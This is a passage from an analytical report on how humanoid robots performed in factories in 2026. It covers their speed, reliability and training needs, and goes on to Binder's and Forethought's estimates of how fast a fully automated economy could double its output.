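Smart Analytics Global is more optimistic. According to TechRepublic, it found that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments in the first half of 2026, up from about 50% a year earlier. "Commercial" could include shops, reception desks and even robots rented out as performers. Counterpoint puts the combined share of manufacturing, warehousing and service at only 37%, so the two estimates are compatible only if Smart Analytics Global counts a lot of entertainment as commercial. IDC (2026) is closer to Counterpoint and found that over 85% of deployments were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours.

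Some manufacturers have much bigger plans. The carmaker BYD wants to put more than 20,000 of its own humanoids into its factories in 2026, according to 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成* (2026). BYD was not among the five largest makers in Counterpoint's third-quarter ranking, when about 800 robots were enough for fifth place, though Counterpoint may not count robots that a company builds for itself.

La Opinión's *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Toyota may need about 400,000 robots of all kinds from 2028, most of them conventional industrial machines. Toyota has not approved a budget. Világgazdaság's *400 ezer új kolléga érkezik a Toyotához, egyikük sem kér fizetést* (2026) adds that 250,000 of the robots would go to suppliers, and that some would replace old ones. Ведомости's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000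 экземпляров* (2026) reports that Toyota is deploying 400,000 humanoids, but this appears to be a misunderstanding. Toyota currently has seven humanoids, made by Agility Robotics, which have worked at its plant in Woodstock, Ontario, since April.

### Speed compared with a human worker

Epoch AI estimates that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. Most available figures come from robot makers, who have an interest in making their products look good, so their admissions of poor performance are more convincing than their claims of success.

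UBTECH told the Financial Times that its Walker S2 humanoid is 30 to 50% as productive as a human worker, and only at certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and checking quality. Infostart's *Csalódást okoztak a humanoid robotok, de tömegével gyártják őket* (2026) reports that UBTECH wants to reach 80% by 2027. Aitu, a Chinese company whose robots load fabric into sewing machines, says they are 20 to 30% as efficient as a worker. At a trade fair in May, 潮新闻's reporter watched one take ten seconds just to bring a piece of fabric to the table.

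BMW has used humanoids for longer than most customers. In 2025, the Figure 02 robot placed sheet-metal parts for welding at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. TimesLIVE's *BMW expands use of humanoid robots at US production plants* (2026) reports that the robot helped produce more than 30,000 cars over ten months. Its successor, Figure 03, has the harder job of taking unsorted parts out of containers and arranging them in the order the assembly line needs. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) reports that Ulrich Wieland, a logistics executive at the plant, told the New York Times that the robots are "still slower than humans".

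Robots can be faster than people at very repetitive jobs. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes a G2 robot that cut threads into holes in aluminium seat-belt parts. A worker took about 18 seconds per part and the robot as little as 12.9, so at its best the robot could finish 40% more parts an hour. But conventional industrial machines have long been good at this kind of work, in which identical rigid parts always arrive in the same place.

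The most careful test, *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026), compared four publicly available vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Each model controlled the same robot arm as it moved items from one bin to another, and the operator did not know which model was running. The best model took about seven times as long per operation as a person controlling the same arm remotely.

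PhAIL's *The VLA Reality Check* puts the best model at only 5% of human throughput in April 2026. The other figure, seven times slower than a human, is equivalent to about 14%. The two figures use different measures and may use different human baselines. Neither covers the private models that companies such as Figure and Tesla use, and those models could be better.

### Reliability over a whole shift

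In the same tests, the robot ran for an average of about four minutes before a person had to help. If each interruption takes 30 seconds to fix, one person could look after about nine robots. A warehouse that moved a worker from picking to supervising robots would then lose output, because the nine robots together would move less than half as many items as that worker could move alone.

Success rates also vary widely from task to task. *RoboColosseum* (2026) compares five AI models on a small robot arm. The best model stacked bowls in 96% of attempts, and the worst in 36%. For stacking cubes, success rates ranged from zero to 84%. The highest average across five tasks was 82%.

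These are short tasks, and errors accumulate over longer ones. If a job has ten steps and the robot succeeds at each step 96% of the time, it completes the job without a mistake in about 66% of attempts. At 82% per step, that falls to 14%. A robot that can notice and correct its own mistakes would do better, so handling unexpected problems matters as much as accuracy.

Xinhua reports much better results from a trial at a Chinese electronics manufacturer. A G2 robot there completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, according to its maker, or one task every 12.6 seconds. But a single good shift is weak evidence of long-term reliability. A robot that failed every 2.7 hours on average would still complete about one in 20 eight-hour shifts without failing, and companies are more likely to publicise their best shifts.

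### How much work a robot does in a year

A robot's effective output depends on how long it runs, how fast it works and how often it succeeds:

effective output = hours run × relative speed × success rate

AgiBot has proposed a similar idea, an "effective work token" or "Worken", to measure what robots do instead of how many a company has made (City News Service, *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share*).

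Aitu's robot is a useful example because the company has published both its speed and its success rate. It separates pieces of fabric correctly 97% of the time, though only for one product category and one type of fabric. If it worked at 25% of human speed for 20 hours a day, 300 days a year, its effective output would be:

6,000 hours × 0.25 × 0.97 ≈ 1,455 hours

That is 73% of what a full-time human does in a 2,000-hour year. If the factory ran only one shift, the robot would do 24%. Aitu's efficiency figure may already include failed attempts, but correcting for that would barely change the result.

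| Robot | Share of a human year, running 2,000 hours | Share of a human year, running 6,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Best open model in PhAIL (5% of human throughput) | 5% | 15% |
| Aitu's robot (25% speed, 97% success) | 24% | 73% |
| Walker S2 (40% of human productivity) | 40% | 120% |
| UBTECH's 2027 target (80% of human productivity) | 80% | 240% |

These figures do not subtract the time people spend supervising or repairing the robots. Even before that subtraction, Aitu's robot running 6,000 hours would supply only a sixth as much labour as one working all year at human speed, so doubling output would take six times as many robots. If the 4,000 or so humanoids that went to factories and warehouses in the first half of 2026 all worked at the level of Aitu's robot, they would replace about 2,900 people.

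Long hours could still make slow robots worth buying. Kelvin Lau, an analyst at Daiwa Capital Markets, thinks 80% of human efficiency could be enough because robots do not need breaks or holidays. Aitu estimates that its robot would pay for itself in about 18 months at its current efficiency. That is a reasonable payback time for factory equipment, but much longer than the six weeks calculated earlier for a robot that works nonstop at human speed.

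Whether a robot can run 20 hours a day also depends on its battery. UBTECH's demonstration robots can change their own batteries, but Jacobs writes in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* that factories will need better power management and more durable joints. A robot that doesn't change batteries loses output while it charges. If it charged for an hour after every two hours of work, it could run for at most 16 hours a day.

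### From delivery to useful work

A new robot usually has to learn its task. Toyota's experimental robot ELEY learned to fold T-shirts after about 1,500 repetitions over two weeks, according to Минфин's *400 тысяч роботов на заводах Toyota* (2026). Two weeks is short for a task the robot will repeat for years, but a factory has many tasks, and its products change. Lou Lingtong, Aitu's general manager, says that adapting movements to unfamiliar materials is still a major problem, so a robot trained on one fabric may struggle with another.

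Recordings of robots doing physical work are also much scarcer than the text used to train chatbots, so companies and governments are building centres to produce more of them. A training centre in the Chinese city of Cixi has 40 robots practising tasks from nine local industries. Once fully running, it should produce more than 90 hours of useful recordings a day, or a little over two hours per robot. At that rate, collecting a million hours would take about 30 years.

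Tesla plans to do this on a much larger scale, with 10,000 to 20,000 of its Optimus humanoids practising a wide range of tasks in an "Optimus Academy", according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. Musk explained that Tesla can collect driving data from millions of cars but has no comparable fleet of robots. If each robot produced as much useful training data as those in Cixi, the academy would collect a million hours in about three to six weeks.

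However, the academy could use more humanoids than the world made in 2025, and those robots would not do paid work. Musk expects design work on Optimus to finish by the end of 2027, when Tesla plans to begin deliveries to other companies. Even if Tesla meets that schedule, outside customers will have only about three years to put the robots to work before the end of 2030.

Before a robot can start paid work, engineers also have to connect it to the customer's machines and adapt it to the building. Xinhua reports that dust and reflections can interfere with a robot's vision, and that a lack of common interfaces and safety standards makes integration more expensive. Some humanoids still need a person to change their hands between tasks. At a factory owned by the carmaker Zeekr, robots practised on site, went back to the laboratory for adjustment, and then returned for more practice.

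A walking robot is harder to make safe than an arm bolted to the floor. An emergency stop can cut power to an arm, but a two-legged robot may fall on someone if it loses power. The employer has to assess such risks before people can work beside the machine. Workers may also resist. Employees have gone on strike over plans to use robots at Hyundai, which owns the robot maker Boston Dynamics.

Robots also need maintenance, because continuous operation wears out joints and causes overheating. AgiBot told Global Times (2026) that designing a robot for mass production and setting up long-term maintenance are "entirely separate challenges". Xiong Rong, a robotics scientist at Zhejiang University, expects wider use of robots to create jobs in maintenance and debugging. If output doubled every few months, companies would have to train technicians for those jobs just as quickly.

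Lou expects companies to spend 2026 to 2028 testing robots in individual processes. He thinks robots that coordinate several tasks will begin to spread between 2028 and 2030. On that schedule, humanoids would still be gradually taking over factory work at the end of Musk's five years.

Delays matter most when production is growing quickly, because a large share of robots are new. If output doubled every 6.4 months, as in Denain and Rivière's scenario, and each robot needed six months to start useful work, about half of robots would be working at the end of 2030. If each needed a year, about a quarter would be working.

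### Lessons from industrial arms

Industrial robot arms spread slowly even though they were faster and more precise than people at many tasks. General Motors began using the first one in 1961, and the world's factories now have about 5 million, or roughly one for every 700 workers worldwide. Even Japan's car industry, one of the most automated in the world, employed more than six people for every robot in 2023 (1,531 robots per 10,000 employees), according to IFR's *Japan's car industry has highest robot installations in five years*.

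Robot arms were slow to spread partly because each installation required engineers to program the movements, build equipment to hold the parts in place and often put up a safety fence. This was worth the expense for a car factory that made the same weld thousands of times a day, but not for a small workshop whose products changed every week.

A robot that could understand instructions and adapt to its surroundings would avoid much of this work, so humanoids could spread faster than robot arms did. But they have to compete with simpler machines. Ben Armstrong of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told the New York Times that humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". General Motors is testing robots with arms and hands but no legs, and ELEY moves on wheels. If these designs are easier to install and maintain, they could speed up automation even while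 humanoids remain rare.

### Could better software remove the delay?

Toyota plans to share training data between plants in different countries, so that robots in one could use skills learned in another. If an update doubled the speed of ten million robots without making them less reliable, it would add as much work as building another ten million. UBTECH's chief brand officer, Michael Tam, argues that deploying more robots will produce more real-world data, which will improve the robots and increase demand for them.

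PhAIL provides good evidence that software limits robots' performance, because a human operating the same arm was much faster. A better model could close most of that gap without new hardware, at least for simple picking tasks.

Robot control models are also improving, which could reduce training time. Many developers now combine vision-language-action models with world models, which predict the results of a movement. Counterpoint says this helps robots handle new tasks with few or no examples. If that worked reliably in ordinary factories, customers could skip much of the training that robots such as ELEY need.

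Tests from 2026 suggest that robots are still far from this. In *RoboColosseum*, the model with the highest average on the small arm closed a laptop in 4% of attempts on a different arm, where another model succeeded in 68%. In PhAIL's tests, blocking one camera reduced one model's performance by 22 percentage points and another's by six. An update that works well on one robot could therefore fail on another with different arms or cameras, or in a factory where a shelf blocks a camera's view.

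Good results in simulation don't prove that a robot can work in new settings. NVIDIA, which makes chips and software for robots, warns that when developers train and test a model in the same simulated environment, a high score may only mean that the model has memorised the setup. Epoch AI considers transfer to new settings the main bottleneck, ahead of speed, and advises against assuming that a robot is capable of it unless a demonstration explicitly shows this.

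More capable general AI could help researchers solve these problems sooner, but it would not remove every delay. Software cannot add fingers to a two-fingered gripper or stop joints from wearing out. It also cannot make up for a shortage of robots. If all 7.5 million humanoids in Denain and Rivière's scenario started work as soon as they were delivered and ran nonstop at human speed, by the end of 2030 they would do the work of 33 million people, or less than 1% of the world's workforce.

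## How fast could an automated economy reproduce itself?

Binder calculates that once machines can do all the work in production, an economy that reinvests everything it makes could grow by about 80 to 160% a year. If people consume part of the output, the range falls to 38 to 77%. Every estimate in this section assumes that full automation has already happened, so none is a forecast for 2030.

### A ceiling on growth

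Consider an economy that makes a single product, which people can either consume or use as machinery. Its growth depends on how much it saves, how much capital it needs and how fast that capital wears out:

growth rate = savings rate ÷ capital-output ratio − depreciation rate

With a capital-output ratio of 3, it takes $300 of capital to produce $100 a year. If 5% of the capital wears out annually, replacing it costs $15. Even if people consume nothing, only $85 is left to add to the capital, an increase of 28%. New machines immediately start making more machines, so this growth compounds continuously, reaching 33% a year.

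The world invests about a quarter of its output. With the same ratio and depreciation, the formula gives growth of 3.3%, close to the real figure. Investing all of it would not raise growth to 28% today, because there would be too few workers to run the extra machines, so each extra machine would add less output. Automation removes that obstacle, since factories could also build the robots that run the machines.

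For the economy to double every year, the capital-output ratio would have to be about 1.35:

1 ÷ 1.35 − 0.05 = 0.69

### Why a machine-building economy grows faster

A ratio of 3 is an average that includes houses, shops and hospitals. An economy could grow faster by concentrating on industries that need little capital to produce a lot of new capital.

Suppose one sector makes capital goods, such as machinery, metals and buildings, and needs $1 of capital for every $1 it produces in a year. The other sector supplies everything else, including haircuts and electricity, and needs $3.50 of capital for every $1 it produces. Each dollar of capital goods also uses 10 cents of the second sector's output, mainly power and transport. If people consume four-fifths of final output, the average capital-output ratio is about 3.1, and the single-sector formula gives a ceiling of 0.28.

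If consumption stops and the second sector makes only what the first one needs, producing $1 of capital goods a year takes $1 of capital in the first sector and 35 cents in the second, or $1.35 in total. That is the ratio required for annual doubling, so the maximum growth rate rises from 0.28 to 0.69 without any change in technology.

This maximum is the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow with given production methods if all output is reinvested. It requires a particular mix of industries, in this case 10 cents of power and transport per dollar of capital goods. Any other ratio would leave some factories or power stations idle.

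The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the rate for any number of industries. In matrix form, the calculation is:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here *x* lists each industry's output. *A* gives the materials and services each industry uses up, *D* gives the replacements for its worn-out capital, and *B* gives the capital it needs per dollar of annual output. The Von Neumann growth rate is the value of *g* at which some mix of industries produces exactly what it needs to expand at that rate.

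### Binder's calculation

Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) applies this method to the United States. It combines the government's 2017 input-output tables, which show what each of 398 sectors buys from the others to make its product, with official figures on each industry's buildings and equipment. It also includes roads, water systems and other public infrastructure, bringing total capital to about $34 trillion.

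He then replaced all human labour with two new sectors, robots and computing. Replacing office workers takes only computing, while replacing physical workers takes both. A robot body costs $30,000 and replaces about four people each earning $70,000 a year, so replacing a dollar of annual physical labour takes about 10 cents of robot capital.

Binder used researcher Joe Carlsmith's central estimate that a million billion calculations a second are enough to match a human brain. On that estimate, a server with eight AI chips could replace about 130 workers. It would cost about $425,000, including its share of the data centre, or 5 cents for each dollar of annual labour it replaces. Binder assumed that factories would otherwise use the same materials and methods as in 2017.

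The result depends heavily on how many hours factories run, so Binder considered four levels of use. "Full capacity" means no machine stands idle during existing shifts. "Emergency" means every plant has staff around the clock, as in wartime, but still stops for maintenance and tool changes. In the last column, plants never stop, which is a theoretical maximum.

The table gives the continuous rate per year, with annual growth in brackets. Each row includes the costs in the rows above it, and bold type marks annual growth above 100%.

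| | Current use | Full capacity | Emergency | Never stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 (84%) | **0.77 (116%)** | **0.85 (134%)** | **1.38 (297%)** |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 (75%) | **0.72 (105%)** | **0.79 (120%)** | **1.26 (253%)** |
| Higher mining and fuel costs | 0.51 (67%) | 0.64 (90%) | **0.70 (101%)** | **1.20 (232%)** |
| Construction lags | 0.45 (57%) | 0.55 (73%) | 0.59 (80%) | **0.95 (159%)** |
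| Consumption | 0.23 (26%) | 0.30 (35%) | 0.32 (38%) | 0.57 (77%) |

Spending on robots and computing would have little effect on how fast an automated economy could grow. In the fastest-growing economy, robot manufacturing accounts for 1.4% of output and data centres for 0.5%. Construction, machinery and metals make up about half, compared with 7% of the US economy today. An automated economy's growth would therefore depend mainly on how fast it could make buildings and heavy equipment. Binder cautions that these shares use today's prices, which would change.

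Construction lags matter more. At a rate of 0.8 per year, the economy more than doubles before a two-year project is finished, and the project's materials produce nothing until then. Binder's table assumes an average lag of one month for equipment and six months for structures. Builders add materials gradually, so a six-month average lag corresponds to about a year of construction. If structures had an average lag of two years, the emergency rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.49, even if equipment arrived instantly and mining costs stayed the same.

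With these lags included, annual growth passes 100% if plants never stop, but not at emergency use. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between these two levels, because robots could do maintenance quickly but machines would still have to cool down. If growth rises evenly between the two, the economy would have to be about 30% of the way from emergency use to the maximum to double every year.

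He also assumes that machines wear out at the same annual rate however many hours they run. If wear rose in proportion to output, the highest rate in the table would be about 0.09 lower, and the emergency rates would barely change.

### How much people consume

The last row comes from a Ramsey model, in which a planner weighs consumption now against consumption later. Without lags, its growth rate is:

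g = (r − ρ) ÷ η

Here *r* is the Von Neumann growth rate, *ρ* is how heavily people discount the future, and *η* is how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If *ρ* is small, the economy reinvests about 1/*η* of the output left after replacing worn-out capital. Most estimates of *η* are between 1 and 2, so this share would range from nearly all to about half.

To double every year, an automated economy would have to reinvest roughly 70% of its net output, even if its plants ran nonstop. Americans currently consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment only replaces worn-out capital. At that rate of consumption, annual growth could not exceed 100%, however heavily plants were used. In an essay for AI Frontiers, Binder calculates that an automated economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, or grow 52% a year.

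Binder thinks competition would push reinvestment higher. Suppose two countries of equal size could each grow at 0.8 per year by reinvesting everything. If one did so and the other reinvested only half, the first would produce about twice as much as the second after two years. Governments worried about military power might accept low consumption for that reason. But most companies invest because they expect customers to buy what they make, and if households bought little, those customers would have to be other companies or the state.

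### Production methods without human workers

Binder considers his estimates conservative because companies chose their 2017 production methods when labour was expensive. He later recalculated the maximum growth rate for an economy that could choose its methods again, using only technology that already exists or that industry has used in the past. His central estimate was 1 to 2 per year, or annual growth of 172 to 639%, which would double the economy every four to eight months.

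Binder started with a rate of 0.68, which assumes emergency use, no permit delays, and construction as fast as the quickest real projects. He then removed everything that companies buy only because they employ people, such as offices, payroll services and vehicle cabs. This raised the rate to 0.88, or annual growth of 141%. He is most confident about this change, since a factory with no human workers clearly does not need a canteen.

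Three less certain changes bring the rate to 1.28, or annual growth of 260%:

- **Better management.** In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant near the top produces about 50% more than the average one from the same inputs. Binder assumes that AI could close about a third of that gap.
- **Cheaper, less durable equipment.** A machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment if the economy doubles every year, because it will do almost all its work when it is a tiny part of the capital stock. Companies could build more machines if each one took fewer resources and wore out sooner.
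- **More labour and less machinery.** Robots and computing would cost about 8% as much as the human workers they replaced. In Binder's model, half of all industries therefore cut their other machinery and buildings by more than half, relative to output.

The estimate for less durable equipment has the weakest evidence. The AI model Claude judged how far engineers could cut the cost of each type of capital, and Binder acknowledges that no measurements support Claude's figures. The effect of cheap labour is also very uncertain, because Binder extrapolated from studies of small wage changes to a wage fall of more than 90%.

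Binder also finds that, assuming free labour, the Von Neumann growth rate for the United States has more than halved since 1947, because industry replaced workers with increasingly expensive machinery. A steel mill from 1947 needed far more workers than a modern one, but much less capital per tonne. With cheap robots as workers, the older design might expand faster.

He found 97 sectors with products similar enough to compare across decades, then had a computer choose the best method for each from five different years. Using the most reliable comparisons and removing offices and other human needs gave a rate of 1.12. To reach rates of 1.69 to 1.84, in the upper half of his range, he had to include less reliable comparisons and assume better management and less durable equipment.

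Construction lags also limit what better methods can achieve. In an economy with a single product, growth with a lag of *τ* years satisfies:

g = r × e^(−gτ)

With a one-year lag, a potential rate *r* of 0.79 gives actual growth of 0.49. Doubling the potential rate to 1.58 raises actual growth only to 0.75, because the same lag reduces growth by a larger proportion when the economy is growing faster.

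Binder has not repeated the calculation of mining costs, and his estimate of 1 to 2 per year also leaves out consumption. If the economy reinvested half its net output, the range would be about 0.5 to 1 per year, or annual growth of 65 to 172%.

### Robot doubling times

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought also estimate that the number of robots could initially double in about a year, using two simpler methods. US manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of capital. At that rate, factories would take about two years to make as much capital as they contain. Continuously reinvesting what they made would shorten this to less than a year and a half, though replacing worn-out equipment would add some time.

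Davidson and Hadshar think round-the-clock operation would more than make up for the cost of replacing workers, and that AI control might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. But the calculation leaves out the capital in the mines, power stations and railways that manufacturers also rely on, while Binder's tables include it. The two estimates are not fully independent, since Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for suggesting this approach.

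Their other method starts from how soon a robot could pay for itself. A robot that did the work of six American labourers earning $40,000 each would do $240,000 worth of work a year and earn back its $100,000 price in five months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a similar method and estimates six months.

However, a robot's price covers only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. If a factory normally spreads its construction cost over ten years, but robot output must double in one, that part of the price becomes about ten times as large. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the doubling time to between one and two years, then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace expensive human engineers and managers. They give this estimate less weight than the one from manufacturing data and at one point describe the likely doubling time as "a few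 years".

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues instead that the number of robots could grow faster than robots can pay for themselves, because outside investors would want a share of such high returns. This investment could speed up growth at the start, when robots are a small part of the economy. But once the whole economy is automated, no outside industry is left to supply the extra machines.

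Davidson and Hadshar also expect growth to accelerate. Manufacturers usually learn to make a product more cheaply as they make more of it, and if robots cost half as much to make, the same resources produce twice as many. They estimate from the record of other industries that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. If the first three doublings took a year each and the next three took six months each, there would be 64 times as many robots after four and a half years, compared with about 23 times as many if every doubling took a year.

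Binder's figures suggest that cheaper robots alone could not produce this acceleration, since even free robots and computing would raise his emergency rate only from 0.79 to 0.85. Buildings, machine tools and power stations would also have to become much cheaper. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that slower improvement in any one type of equipment could hold back the rest.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. One reader objected that solar panels take a long time to produce as much energy as it took to make them. Binder explains that this energy payback time limits the growth of any economy that depends on such panels. With a payback time of one year, the continuous growth rate could not exceed 1 per year. Another reader replied that no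 law of physics requires solar technology to take a year to repay its energy, since duckweed, a small water plant, can double in a day or two.

### Growth models

Robin Hanson reached a similar conclusion in a 2001 model in which computers gradually take over human jobs. Assuming that computers keep getting cheaper, he found that economic growth could rise by a factor of ten or more. A tenfold rise would take world growth from today's 3% to 30% a year, while annual doubling would require a rise of about 33-fold. Hanson's model uses broad totals for labour, computers and other capital, whereas Binder's tables include the individual industries that would have to expand.

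Trammell and Korinek (2025) find that automating production would greatly raise growth under a wide range of assumptions, because machines could then make more machines. Automating research as well would speed up the rise in growth, but automating research alone might not be enough. Their result supports the basic idea behind Binder's calculation but does not depend on data about factories.

Trammell and Korinek note that growth of this kind usually requires capital to replace labour easily. Otherwise, additional machines are worth less and less without additional workers. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which this condition does not have to hold at first. Machines start out needing human workers, but production generates data that helps automate more tasks, until capital can do all of them. Output in the model then becomes infinite in a finite time, which is impossible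 in a real economy, but the route to full automation does not depend on that result.

The growth rate can stay constant only if the economy can reproduce every input it needs. Suppose land or some other fixed resource earns 5% of income in a Cobb–Douglas economy. Doubling all machines, robots and buildings would then multiply output by 2^0.95, or 1.93, so output per unit of capital would fall by about 3% with each doubling. The decline would matter little over five doublings, but after ten, output per unit of capital would be nearly 30% lower.

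The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* (2023) argues that sustaining 3% growth in an advanced economy is already hard, which should make much higher rates less believable. Binder answers that rich economies now depend on new ideas for growth because they cannot manufacture workers. The difficulty of finding new ideas is therefore weak evidence about how fast an economy that can manufacture workers would grow.

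### Averages across industries

An input-output table treats every product in a sector as if it needed the same inputs. With free labour and current use, Binder's rate for the United States is 0.61 with 398 sectors and 0.57 with the 71 broader sectors he used in the second part of the series to keep the calculations fast enough. To check whether the United States was unusual, he also used an international dataset with 45 sectors, which gave 0.54 for the United States and comparable rates for most of the other rich countries he studied. He attributes both lower US figures to the broader categories, which average industries that need a lot of capital with industries that need little. This suggests that averaging makes the estimate too low, although the international version also uses different data on capital.

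Even with 398 sectors, Binder's model could miss a bottleneck. Its figures for capital per dollar of output cover only about 70 broad industries, so a chip factory has the same ratio as the rest of the electronics industry. If advanced chips need much more capital than average electronics, and robots cannot work without those chips, the model will underestimate the cost of expansion.

### Advanced chips

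Some readers of Binder's series thought advanced chip production might be the main obstacle to annual doubling. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses light of a very short wavelength to print tiny circuit patterns. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines, which contain thousands of specialised parts.

Binder, writing as djbinder in the online discussion, replied that chips make up too small a share of the capital stock to limit growth much, even with pessimistic assumptions about their cost. If chip plants take a long time to build, the economy can start more of them earlier. He added that his calculation describes an economy that already has the best mix of industries, so it does not show how quickly today's chip industry could expand.

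This answers the objection about cost, but not the one about lithography. A small industry can still stop production if its product has no substitute and more money cannot speed up its output. Binder acknowledged that he had not investigated chips in detail and might have missed a problem hidden inside a larger sector. Another reader suggested that older types of chips would be much easier to scale up, and these might be enough for some of the work, though they use more energy per calculation.

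### Computing needs

The amount of computing needed to replace a worker is extremely uncertain. The highest figure in Carlsmith's plausible range for the human brain is 10,000 times the lowest. If the real requirement were 100 times Binder's central estimate, a $425,000 server would replace 1.3 workers instead of 130. Computing would then cost $327,000 per worker, far more than the robot body.

Binder tested a case in which robots and computing both cost ten times as much. The emergency rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46, which reduces annual growth from 120% to 58%. If plants never stop, annual growth is still about 99%, before accounting for mining costs, construction lags and consumption. Growth would remain extraordinary by today's standards, but Binder's table shows a large effect, contrary to his statement in an AI Frontiers essay that a tenfold cost increase would not affect growth significantly.

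He accepts that computing costs 1,000 times higher would greatly slow growth. He expects any such period to be short, because the cost of running AI of a given ability has been falling rapidly. That is plausible, but it relies on future improvements that his main calculation deliberately leaves out.

### Ore and oil

Poorer mineral ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02. Copper ore now contains about 0.5% copper on average. Binder estimates that by the time the economy was five times its present size, miners would have to use ore with about 0.25%, which would double the capital needed per tonne of copper. Manufacturers could replace copper with aluminium in many electrical products. Iron ore would hardly get worse.

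Copper would become harder to obtain once the economy reached ten times its present size. The ore would then contain about 0.15% copper, close to the level at which the metal no longer forms separate mineral grains. Extracting copper from ordinary rock could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as extracting it from ore. With annual doubling, the economy would pass that size in the fourth year, and further growth would require substitutes for copper or new sources, such as the deep seabed.

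Oil would run short much sooner. About 1.5 trillion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that doubling the world's capital stock would use 0.7 to 1 trillion barrels, and increasing it fivefold would use 2.5 to 3.5 trillion. Natural gas could last until the economy was eight to ten times as large, and coal for much longer, but burning that much would do enormous damage to the climate.

Binder replies that the economy could switch to electricity from other sources, though with current production methods this would slow growth. The emergency rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.45 with solar panels and batteries, or to 0.50 with nuclear power, even without counting construction lags. Both rates are lower than his summary figure of 0.59, which includes lags but only a doubling of mining and fuel costs. So 0.59 is probably too high for an economy that has stopped using fossil fuels, unless clean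 power becomes cheaper than he assumes.

### The work that machines would have to do

Binder acknowledges that the first four parts of his series assumed machines could do the work. The person who shared Moorhouse's podcast interview with him, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

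An economy devoted entirely to growth would hardly use waiters, doctors or teachers, so fully automating industry would not require robots to replace them. Binder studied the jobs such an economy would need and found that more than half of their tasks were either unnecessary or could be done remotely. Another 6% involved operating vehicles and machines, and 8% involved inspecting things or reading instruments. The remaining third required movement and manual dexterity.

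About half of that manual work takes place in factories, where engineers can design the surroundings to suit machines. Another 32% is outdoor work, such as construction, and 18% is mainly maintenance and repair. Binder thinks AI that could do any remote job could also learn to control machines for most of these tasks. But workers still assemble nearly all wiring harnesses by hand, because loose cables are hard for machines to handle. Binder also has not assessed construction work task by task.

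Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold, or slightly more than four doublings, before the economy ran short of labour, because workers freed from the other tasks could move to the remaining ones. This would require nearly everyone in industry to learn the remaining work, which would be much easier if that work were threading cables than if it were repairing a chip plant.

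## How long would today's economy need to reach that speed?

Binder calculates that even if machines could do every job in production tomorrow, US energy output would take at least 2.4 years to double, and more likely about four. Today's economy makes too few of the machines, metals and buildings that fast growth requires, so it would have to expand those industries first. If full automation began on 1 January 2027, the doubling time for energy output would not fall to about a year until 2031, and only under his most favourable assumptions.

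### Too few machines that make machines

Construction, machinery and metals make up about 7% of the US economy, but maximum growth requires them to make up half. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people consume 80 of them. For total output to double while consumption stays the same, all other output must rise from 20 units to 120. Factories cannot raise it sixfold at once, because existing machine-tool factories have to make the machine tools for new ones.

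Binder expects investors to outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers at the start of the boom. Physical goods would become more expensive for a while, and factories might even hire more people.

### Starting from a small automated sector

Binder's simplest model leaves today's economy as it is and adds an automated sector beside it. Investors put a fixed share of GDP into this sector every year, and the sector reinvests everything it makes. Total output has doubled once the new sector produces as much as the old economy, which takes:

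first doubling time = ln(1 + *g* × *k* ÷ *s*) ÷ *g*

Here *g* is the Von Neumann growth rate, *k* is the capital-output ratio and *s* is the share of GDP invested. If *g* is 0.6 and *k* is 3, investing 13% of GDP a year doubles output in 4.5 years, and investing 0.1% doubles it in 12.5 years. Binder's results are similar, at about five and twelve years. Investing 130 times as much shortens the time by only eight years because the sector's own growth soon matters far more than outside investment.

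Americans spend roughly 13% of GDP on buildings, equipment and housing, but most of that replaces things that have worn out. If investors diverted all of it, the old economy would start to shrink, which the model doesn't include. If they could divert only 4% of GDP, the first doubling would take 6.4 years.

### Rebuilding the economy industry by industry

Binder's main model divides the US economy into 71 industries. A planner decides at each moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and where to build more, within this limit:

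new capital ≤ output − materials used up − replacement of worn-out capital − consumption

Foreign trade and the consumption of every product stay at today's levels, while the planner moves as quickly as possible towards the mix of industries that grows fastest. This strategy is based on an economic result called the turnpike theorem. On a long journey, a driver saves time by going to the motorway first, even if it is slightly out of the way. Similarly, to have as many shoes as possible in ten years, an economy should first build machines that make machines, and switch to shoes near the end.

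In this model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months because both industries start out small. Utilities, which mainly supply electricity and gas, take the longest because they are already large and power stations need a lot of capital. Binder uses utility output as a proxy for the size of the economy, since every industry needs energy.

If plants run around the clock, as in his emergency case, energy output first doubles after 2.4 years. The second doubling takes 1.4 years and the third 1.1, so the economy is close to its maximum growth rate after 4.9 years. If plants run only as much as they do now, the first doubling takes 4.3 years.

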